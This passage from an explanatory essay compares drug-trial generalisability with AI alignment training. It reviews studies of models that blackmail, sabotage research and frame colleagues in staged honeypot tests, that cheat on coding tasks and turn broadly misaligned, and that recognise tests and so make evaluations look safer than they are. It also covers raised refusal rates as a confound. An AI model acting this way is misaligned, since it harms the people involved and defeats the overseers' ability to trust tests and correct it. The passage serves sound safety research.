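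The remaining gap could come from frailty, poverty or more severe disease, none of which a count of illnesses captures well. Participants may also have received better care than other patients, or sponsors may have failed to report some events. Hanlon and colleagues doubt that better care and missing reports could explain such large differences, and one pattern in their data supports this view. The ratio across type 2 diabetes trials was 0.46, but many of the trials with ratios close to 1 had recruited high-risk patients, such as people with kidney disease.

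Trials that recruit from a neglected group do not necessarily enrol its typical members. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* (Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) examined 110 trials of blood pressure drugs, 11 of which accepted only people aged 60 or over. As expected, participants in these 11 had more serious adverse events than those in the other trials. But after adjustment for age and sex, patients in the community who started similar drugs had 4.8 times as many serious events as participants in the trials for older people, and 4.2 times as many as participants in the other trials. The older people who joined these trials were therefore unusually healthy.

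### Whether the treatment works equally well

A sicker patient may still get the same effect from a drug. To check this, researchers have to separate how an illness changes a patient's outlook from how it changes the treatment's effect. In a simplified form, the standard model is

outcome = a + bT + cM + dTM,

where T is 1 for a patient on the treatment and 0 for one in the comparison group, and M is the number of other illnesses. The treatment's effect is b for a patient with no other illness. Each additional illness changes the outcome by c without treatment, which is a difference in baseline. It changes the effect of treatment by d. If d is zero, the treatment does as much for a patient with three other illnesses as for a patient with none.

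In *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*, Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023) fitted models of this kind, adjusted for age and sex, to data from 128,331 participants in 120 trials. They found no evidence that other illnesses changed how well any of the treatments worked. They got the same result when they looked separately at the six most common accompanying illnesses for each condition, and at blood pressure, kidney function and other measurements.

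This is more reassuring for some drugs than for others. Hanlon and colleagues expressed most of their results as multiples of the smallest difference that matters clinically. For SGLT2 inhibitors, a type of diabetes drug, the interval for d ran from −0.01 to 0.02, so three additional illnesses would change the benefit by a trivial amount. For corticosteroids in asthma, it ran from −1.07 to 0.54, so a single additional illness could change the effect by a clinically important amount without the analysis detecting it.

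The data also include few patients with more than three other illnesses, although such patients are common in practice. A treatment effect that stays the same from zero to three illnesses may change at six. Likewise, a trial that excludes people with failing kidneys can show only that milder differences in kidney function do not matter. The only side effect Hanlon and colleagues examined was bleeding on anticoagulants, so they would have missed the problem with spironolactone even if RALES had been among their trials.

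Trials are poor at detecting effect modifiers even among the patients they enrol. Suppose that half the participants in a trial have some characteristic. The estimated effect in each half has about twice the variance of the estimate for the whole trial, so the difference between the halves has about four times the variance. An investigator therefore needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the drug's average effect, and most trials recruit only enough to detect the average effect itself.

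The opposite error is to test many characteristics and find a modifier by chance. If six irrelevant characteristics each have a 5 per cent chance of looking important, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. In *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined protocols for pooling data on individual patients from several trials. The median number of planned modifier analyses was also six, and only 12 of the 336 protocols that included such analyses stated which way any characteristic would change the effect. When Gao and colleagues compared 166 published reports with their protocols, they found that researchers had carried out the planned analyses without omissions or additions in only 32. A modifier reported in these studies therefore needs further checking, especially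 when nobody predicted it from how the drug works.

### Cancer patients with a poor prognosis

Most of the evidence for constant effects comes from patients who were well enough to enter a trial. Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a wider group in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*. They imitated 11 trials in which a cancer treatment had proved beneficial, using records from about 280 American cancer clinics to compare patients who had received the new treatment with those who had received the older one.

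Orcutt and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each patient's risk of death, based on details such as age, weight loss and blood tests. They divided the patients in each imitated trial into three equal groups by predicted risk. Because doctors had chosen the treatments instead of assigning them at random, the researchers then weighted the patients so that those on the new and old treatments had similar recorded characteristics.

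The new treatments extended median survival by less than the trials had reported, and the shortfall grew with risk. The median shortfall across the trials was 2.3 months in the low-risk group, 4.2 in the middle group and 5.7 in the high-risk group. For four of the trials, the measure was survival without the cancer getting worse. In seven of the 11 imitated trials, high-risk patients did not gain more than three months, a common threshold for a worthwhile benefit.

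A gain in months can shrink simply because a very sick patient has fewer months to extend. Dividing each gain by survival on the older treatment gives a rough relative effect. The results for four of the trials vary widely:

| Trial | Cancer | Gain, low-risk patients | Gain, high-risk patients | Gain in the original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | Lung | 7.0 months (71%) | 3.3 months (73%) | 8.7 months (85%) |
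| KEYNOTE-189 | Lung | 4.0 months (21%) | 0.4 months (9%) | 11.4 months (108%) |
| PALOMA-2 | Breast | 10.2 months (46%) | 1.6 months (16%) | 13.1 months (90%) |
| CHAARTED | Prostate | −2.2 months (−3%) | 11.7 months (54%) | 13.6 months (31%) |

FLAURA fits a constant relative effect almost perfectly. High-risk patients gained less than half as many months as low-risk patients, but the same proportion. In KEYNOTE-189 and PALOMA-2, high-risk patients gained less both in months and proportionally, so a difference in baseline alone cannot explain the smaller gain. In CHAARTED, their proportional gain was larger. Ten of the 11 imitated trials had figures for both groups, and in eight of these the proportional gain was smaller for high-risk patients.

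This is evidence that some cancer treatments work less well in patients with a poor prognosis, but the imitations often failed to reproduce the original trials' results. Even among patients who met the original trials' strict entry criteria, the overall effect fell inside the original trial's confidence interval in five of 11 cases, and on average it was 35 per cent weaker. Doctors may have chosen the new treatment for patients who differed in ways that the records do not show. Some patients on the older treatment also switched to the new one later, which makes the two treatments look more alike. Comparing risk groups with each other is safer than comparing them with the original trial, because the same method produced both figures, although hidden differences may be larger among the frailest patients.

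The written entry criteria seem to explain little of the gap. About 60 per cent of high-risk patients met the strict criteria, against more than 90 per cent of low-risk patients. When Orcutt and colleagues kept only patients who met these criteria, the gain in median survival changed by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. Three months is a loose threshold, since many of the gains were smaller than that. The result still suggests that doctors select patients with a good prognosis for trials from among those who meet the written criteria.

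### How a constant effect can still do harm

Hanlon and colleagues found no change in treatment effects in 2023, whereas Orcutt and colleagues found a substantial one. Both results may be right. The 120 trials assigned treatment randomly, which makes their comparisons trustworthy, but their participants were fairly healthy. The cancer records include much sicker people, but their treatment was not randomly assigned. A treatment could work equally well across the patients in ordinary trials but lose its effect in people close to death. The studies also measured different outcomes. Most of the 120 trials measured markers such as blood sugar or lung function, while the cancer study mainly measured survival, which depends on much besides the drug.

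Whether an effect is "the same" also depends on the scale used. Hanlon and colleagues looked for a constant difference in absolute units for markers and a constant ratio for events such as fractures.

A constant ratio can still leave a patient worse off. For an outcome such as death,

net benefit = baseline rate × relative reduction − added harm.

Suppose a disease kills 20 in every 100 untreated trial patients. A drug prevents a quarter of these deaths, saving 5 lives, but kills 1 patient through a side effect, for a net gain of 4 lives. Now suppose that in every 100 patients the trial excluded, the disease kills only 12 if untreated and the side effect kills 5. The drug still prevents a quarter of the deaths from the disease, which is 3, but there is a net loss of 2 lives.

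This pattern is realistic, because trials tend to select in both directions. He and colleagues observe that investigators often seek patients at high risk of the event the drug should prevent and avoid patients at high risk of side effects. They cite trials of ACE inhibitors for chronic kidney disease, in which doctors had to treat between 9 and 25 patients for about three years to prevent one case of kidney failure. In ordinary patients the estimate is over 100, because fewer would have reached kidney failure and more die of something else first. Their example for side effects is aspirin after a stroke or a similar event, which causes about five times as many fatal bleeds in patients over 75 as in younger ones.

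### Predictions for alignment data

If the comparison with trials holds, the rate of misbehaviour before alignment training should differ between the situations that alignment data covers and those it leaves out. It will probably be higher in the excluded situations, because they include long tasks with tools, which give a model more ways to do damage. If training then cut misbehaviour by the same proportion in both, more would remain in the excluded situations.

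The trials for older people suggest that including some members of an excluded group may not fill the gap if those members are unrepresentative. In Anthropic's later training chats, tools were available but unused, much as the older people in the trials were healthy 70-year-olds. A developer who measures misbehaviour in such chats should expect to underestimate it in real work with tools, just as the blood pressure trials had far fewer serious events than occurred in the community.

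Alignment training may well reduce misbehaviour by a similar proportion across situations within the range that the data covers. A longer conversation or an unfamiliar topic would be like a patient with one or two additional illnesses. The clinical evidence supports this prediction much less when several unfamiliar features occur together, as when a model works alone for hours, controls a mailbox and learns that someone plans to shut it down. This is the least secure of the predictions drawn here from medicine, because a drug acts on much the same biology in every patient, and there is no comparable reason why a network should apply what it learned in one situation to another.

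Harm should also be more common in situations with particular features, and the way the training works may indicate which ones. Kidney function matters for spironolactone because the drug acts on the kidneys, which also have to remove the excess potassium. Much safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but in the mailbox test nobody asked for blackmail. The absence of a harmful request is therefore a better candidate for an effect modifier than an unusual topic is. A developer could test this by predicting the direction of the effect and then changing only that feature. Most of the protocols in Gao and colleagues' review did not state a predicted direction.

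Finally, the same rate of misbehaviour should do more damage where nobody is checking. Requiring a person to approve each email before a model sends it is like testing the potassium of a patient on spironolactone. The underlying tendency stays the same, but someone can step in before it causes serious harm. If Wei and colleagues are right about why Tayside avoided what happened in Ontario, checking has to grow with use. Tayside's doctors doubled both the number of patients on the drug and the number of blood tests. A company that gave its agents twice as much work with the same number of reviewers would halve the checking per task.

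## Experiments in which good conduct stayed close to the training situations

Claude 4's alignment data contained almost nothing like the mailbox in Anthropic's fictional company, but that alone does not prove that the gap caused the blackmail. To find the cause, Kutasov and colleagues changed the training data and measured which changes helped. They relied mainly on three honeypot evaluations, staged tests that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. The model can blackmail an employee in one test, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third.

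### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues first considered three hypotheses. Alignment training might have rewarded such conduct by accident. The conduct might have spread from the rest of post-training, which teaches skills. Or alignment training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction in which an AI behaves badly, and a model that treats the mailbox scenario as the start of a dramatic story may continue it the same way.

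Two results count against the idea that training accidentally rewarded blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues put a small Claude model through a reduced version of post-training that focused on alignment data. Its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early, whereas a reward for blackmail should have raised it. In another experiment, a model that had gone through only pretraining and some supervised fine-tuning on general transcripts, with no reinforcement learning, blackmailed someone in over 60 per cent of runs. Those transcripts came from a production training run and may have carried over some of its effects, but the result still suggests the tendency was there early.

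An experiment that varied an AI's name supports the idea that models fall back on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, changing only the AI's name. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though the rate was still quite high for Claude. They interpret this to mean that alignment training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, and that the model could slip out of that character. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. The name experiment involved sabotage, so it is only indirect evidence about the blackmail.

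The case against skills training as a cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they don't test whether training on code or maths does damage. They also cite the success of better alignment data, but such data could help whatever the cause was. A gap in training coverage is the best-supported explanation, though skills training may have made things worse.

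### Near-copies of the test

To fill the suspected gap in the training data, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They sampled responses and used another model to keep only those in which the assistant did not act unethically. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots from 22 to 15 per cent.

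The effect was surprisingly small for data so close to the test situation, given that every transcript showed the right action. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's feedback training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations.

The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the responses. They added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation, and removed them before training. The best version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, be open about its actions and leave final decisions to humans. In one of the resulting transcripts, an AI could falsify performance data in response to an unfair comparison with a rival system. It explained why this would be wrong, then decided to finish its urgent work and object to the comparison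 through the proper channels. Training on such responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered for good actions | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
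| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

### What the test measures after training on it

A low score on the honeypots is useful because it suggests good conduct in other situations too. Training on near-copies weakens that link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model whose good conduct is general passes a honeypot 95 per cent of the time, while a model that behaves well only in its training situations passes 20 per cent of the time. A reviewer who thinks the two equally likely and then sees a pass should put the chance of general good conduct at

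0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83 per cent.

If the training situations include near-copies of the honeypot, the narrow model also passes 95 per cent of the time. The same calculation then gives 50 per cent, so the reviewer learns nothing from the pass.

A similar pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, so a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

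Kutasov and colleagues also report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score deserves little weight, partly because Anthropic trained that model on near-copies of the test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's tests at release, also reports that the model remarked on being in a test so often that this "largely invalidated" the three honeypot scenarios. Willison, who writes about AI models, quotes Anthropic explaining that it withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. The perfect scores of later models are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train them on near-copies.

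### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most effective dataset in the table, which contains no honeypots, a user asks the model for advice when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. In one example, the user protects a power grid from cyberattacks. Automated defences need human approval before they affect more than 10 per cent of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, so the user asks whether to raise the limit. The model declines to pick a number and suggests faster approval, with automatic action only for steps that are easy to reverse. The model has no tools, and its own future is not at stake.

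Three million tokens of such advice improved the honeypot results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the honeypots did. The advice also produced the best overall score in an older version of the automated audit, which included situations that neither dataset covered.

This result qualifies Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that a model's answers about described scenarios are unlikely to reflect how it acts as an agent, because agents receive messier information, have more possible actions and interact with their surroundings. They think alignment training on short text exchanges has the same flaw. Claude 4's blackmail fits their argument, but the advice dataset shows that training on chat can change conduct in an agentic setting if the answers have the right content.

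To produce the content, a model first drew up principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. It used them to generate dilemmas, improved the wording of the prompts and drafted answers. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step that improved the prompts, misbehaviour was 2 per cent, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no additional training.

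The advice dataset was also closer to the honeypots than its format suggests. The procedure began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, taking extreme action to advance the model's own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that problem. The dataset still excluded situations in which the model acts autonomously, but it covered the principle that those situations tested. So the experiment shows that a principle can carry over from advising to acting. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet thought of, although the better audit score is encouraging.

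### Changing what the model falls back on

If a model falls back on pretraining in situations its alignment data doesn't cover, better pretraining material should help even if the alignment examples stay the same. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on model-written documents. These were texts about the constitution in the style of blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, along with fiction about AIs that behave well. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the same kind of general transcripts as a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

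Training on fourteen million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. A larger mixture that emphasised stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

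Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that features for AIs in science fiction became less active on honeypot prompts over the course of post-training. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. This decline would be expected if the model had stopped treating the scenarios as science fiction, but it does not show that the change improved the model's conduct.

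Models trained on documents about the constitution recalled it more accurately, and made up less about it, than models trained on the same documents rewritten as chat questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they did more than memorise the documents. The blackmail rate remained high at 19 per cent, but it was still falling as the collection approached 350 million tokens.

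These documents show that alignment data can affect how a model behaves in an excluded situation without resembling that situation. Because the documents are themselves alignment data, we cannot infer from them how a model behaves without any alignment data.

### Tools that the model never uses

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reinforcement learning environments. The originals covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to get round the model's safeguards, with little or no system prompt. The new versions kept the user's request and added unused tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts, some of which described situations where helping might seem acceptable. Mixing the new versions with the originals made the model improve slightly faster on the honeypots.

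The gain was statistically significant but small, as the trials that enrolled unusually healthy older people would suggest. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Even so, an easy change to existing data improved conduct.

### A model that learned to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), showed that skills training can cause misconduct, which the experiments on Claude's blackmail had left open. They trained an Anthropic model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it learned to cheat. It then misbehaved in tests unrelated to code. Such broad misconduct after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Training on human feedback with ordinary chat prompts corrected the model's conduct in chat,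 but it still misbehaved in agentic tests.

The problem is more serious here than in a model whose earlier training had caused no misconduct. Chat training could not undo the agentic misconduct that an earlier stage had caused, and it made that misconduct harder to find, because anyone who then tested the model only in chat would have seen good conduct.

Because Anthropic's model and training environments are not public, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models to repeat the first part of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In some runs, the models' instructions described the cheats, and in others the models learned about them from about 70,000 artificial documents. All four models learned to cheat in at least some of the runs with instructions, but only the two Olmo models did with documents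 alone.

The wider misconduct was inconsistent and depended heavily on the test. The table shows the four Olmo runs that learned about the cheats from documents.

| Model and run | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to questions about alignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 25% |
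| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% |

The increase in framing was significant for both model sizes. But the overall increase for the first 7B run is uncertain, because a comparison model that could not cheat also drifted towards misconduct. Document training alone raised misconduct in two of the four models, so cheating is not the only possible cause in every case. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase in theirs. Golechha and colleagues did not follow the cheating with chat-based feedback training, so the evidence that such training fails to repair the misconduct still comes from the Anthropic experiment. Their results support one part of that experiment's findings, since the models' answers to questions gave little warning of how often they would frame a colleague.

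### Whether alignment survives later training

Alignment training is often followed by more training on something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that began reinforcement learning better aligned, after training on documents or high-quality examples, stayed better aligned than the others throughout it. But the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so this stage was also alignment training. Companies that adapt a finished model to their own work may use no safety examples.

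Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or coding, then tested them on harmful tasks that involved using tools.

| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
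| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in every case, but not always because fine-tuning had weakened alignment. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning than before, yet completed four times as many. Before fine-tuning, it had neither completed nor refused 83 per cent of them, so much of its apparent good conduct came from lack of skill. Llama's and Gemini's refusals, by contrast, fell sharply.

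The later training seems to have covered up Llama's refusals more than erased them. Before fine-tuning, all of its refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". The fine-tuning demonstrations taught it to begin with an action instead. When Hahm and colleagues forced its answers to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones. They then searched for opening phrases that would not disrupt harmless tasks. The best ones greatly increased refusals and reduced performance by only 1.8 per cent, so the models could still tell many harmful tasks from harmless ones.

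In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) obtained a more hopeful result with a different notion of safety. Most of the study's 144 tasks are legitimate requests that need care. One is a request to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the new dose and entered it in the records.

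All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's main collection scored poorly on safety, though many had already had safety training from their developers. On a scale from 0 to 3, one evaluator scored them between 1.23 and 1.80, compared with 2.62 for GPT-5. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The safety training seems not to have generalised to agentic work, but Plaut did not test the models as they were before that training, when they may have been even less safe.

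Plaut then trained four models for safety on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. After this training, Qwen asked for the missing dose. A second round of training rewarded helpfulness alone. To measure how much of the improvement survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

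Persistence averaged 0.84 across the four models, with individual results between 0.64 and 1.05. Scores of 2.24, 1.40 and 2.40 in the formula, for example, would give 0.84. Helpfulness gains, by contrast, almost disappeared when safety training came second. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to have much effect.

The later training in this study also used the same risky tasks as the safety training. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in this study's data, so preferring the more helpful answer did not usually mean preferring the more dangerous one. In Hahm and colleagues' study, the models' developers had done the safety training, and the later examples taught a new format in which every request was harmless and the right response was always to act. Safety training may therefore last better when it uses the same kind of situation as the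 later training. Neither study tested this directly, and the two also differed in training method and in what counted as safe.

### Rival explanations

In Anthropic's results, the quality of the responses made a larger difference than whether the training data covered the test situation. Training on filtered near-copies of that situation barely helped, while training on advice, which did not cover it, nearly eliminated misbehaviour.

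*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) suggests a reason. It reports that agentic training data from a model instructed to misbehave still taught misconduct after the harmful actions were filtered out. Without such instructions, the amount of misconduct depended on which model had written the data. The tendency may lie in the choice of words or in the order of tool calls, and the paper does not settle which. Anthropic's filtered near-copies came from Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in such situations itself, so they may have carried traces of that tendency even where the action was right. New instructions for writing the responses would have changed those traces as well as adding ethical reasoning, so the experiments cannot prove that the reasoning itself caused the difference.

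Data volume is a weaker explanation. Training on more near-copies or more documents helped, but the advice dataset did as well as one 28 times its size. Kutasov and colleagues also got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

Test recognition is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a model could behave well in honeypots if it has learned what they look like. The experimental models cannot have remembered the published blackmail test, because their pretraining ended before Anthropic released it. Recognition also does not easily explain the difference between 15 and 3 per cent, since both datasets contained the same kind of scenario. Nor does it easily explain why training on advice worked, since the advice contained no honeypots.

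For the released models, the evidence is mixed. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing the model's internal signs of this recognition increased its misconduct in some cases. Anthropic found that the same kind of intervention left Claude Opus 4.6's misconduct near zero on all three honeypots. But the model still showed fairly high levels of unspoken recognition, and its misconduct rose moderately in the broader audit. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

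Safe conduct may also be harder to generalise than competence. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher who ignores safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the agents with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble with new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. If so, adding agentic examples will not be enough when they cover only some of the tasks. Plaut's safety training did carry over to new tasks, but those tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks.

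Most of the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which sells it. The company designed the honeypots, wrote the training data with its own models and ran the broader audit. It had a reason to find that its new methods work, although it also published the failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, still found misconduct in recent models when they searched for new scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results with other base models. Outside researchers can test Claude's behaviour, but without access to its weights they cannot repeat the comparison between training Claude on near-copies and training it on advice.

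## Experiments in which narrow training changed conduct widely

Outside researchers can, however, fine-tune other models on a narrow set of examples and measure how far the change spreads. The best-known result comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every training answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

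The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions 20 per cent of the time, for example by recommending that AI enslave humans or by praising Nazi ideology, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These figures come from a few selected questions, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see such answers. But the effect, called emergent misalignment, is easy to reproduce. Since the first report in February 2025, other groups have caused it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and Anthropic's researchers have found it in a model that had learned to cheat.

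### Why bad code might make a model malicious

Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out what in the data mattered. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and training a model to comply with harmful requests made it compliant but not hostile. In the third, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. That model gave ordinary answers to the eight questions. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind an answer matters more than its content.

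One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, often called personas, and that post-training makes one of them the default. Insecure code could then change the default. In a simplified form,

odds of a malicious character after an example = odds before × P(example | malicious) ÷ P(example | ordinary).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the malicious character starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and hides a flaw in 80 per cent of its code, while the ordinary assistant does so in 2 per cent. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 40, so after two flawed answers the malicious character is more likely than the ordinary one. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay the same. This calculation explains why a narrow example could have wide effects and why the third comparison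 showed none, although fine-tuning does not literally carry it out.

Betley and colleagues also describe work by other researchers who found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Adding or removing such patterns changes how much a model misbehaves, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. Alignment training does not explain the misbehaviour, because a base model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers.

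This broad effect was still stronger when prompts resembled the training data. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which produced many instances of 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers. The fine-tuned model misbehaved most when questions had the same format as the number exercises.

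Including pictures in test questions can also change how much misalignment a test detects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and scored the worst of three answers for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 70.7 for questions with pictures and 41.2 for text-only questions. When they adjusted fewer of the model's parameters, the averages were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have detected almost none of the misalignment.

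### Rewarding good conduct

If training on bad examples can change conduct this widely, training on good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a model write conversations that call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or willingness to accept correction, in one of 12 domains, such as law or music. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. In a good answer, the model looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots that are charging and says when to abort.

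These conversations replaced 5 per cent of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone. The researchers then tested both models on 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes. The model trained on traits did better on 44, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. Deceptive use of tools fell from 91.3 to 67.8 per cent in one test, although the training had not specifically rewarded good conduct with tools.

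In the most impressive result, a model whose added conversations were all about health beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with one significant decline. The average gain across the 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left out every conversation about health or science and still saw gains on health evaluations similar to those from the full dataset, which had improved 9 of 10.

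The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded. Rewarding the traits improved the model on seven of 10 representative evaluations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of them. Adding the right situations to a dataset would apparently not help if the answers were graded only for helpfulness. Anthropic's results also suggest this, since near-copies of the honeypots helped little until its researchers improved the answers.

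Part of the gain may come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and 2.7 against 1.5 per cent in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions both had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured traits it had been trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. The gain almost vanished in a test for covert rule-breaking, where the scores were 0.549 and 0.551, and in a test for deceptive reasoning. Refusing may be the right response in such tests, but learning to refuse more often is a smaller achievement than learning better judgement.

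The gains were also smaller on data from real ChatGPT use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used such data, and the model improved on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The comparison is rough because some evaluations have more room for improvement than others, but 3.6 points is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

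The training did make good conduct harder to undo. An instruction to play a careless medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health evaluations by 0.25 and the trained model's by only 0.12. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model outside medicine. In that test, however, the comparison model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement learning run might have had the same effect.

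### Whether there is one underlying trait

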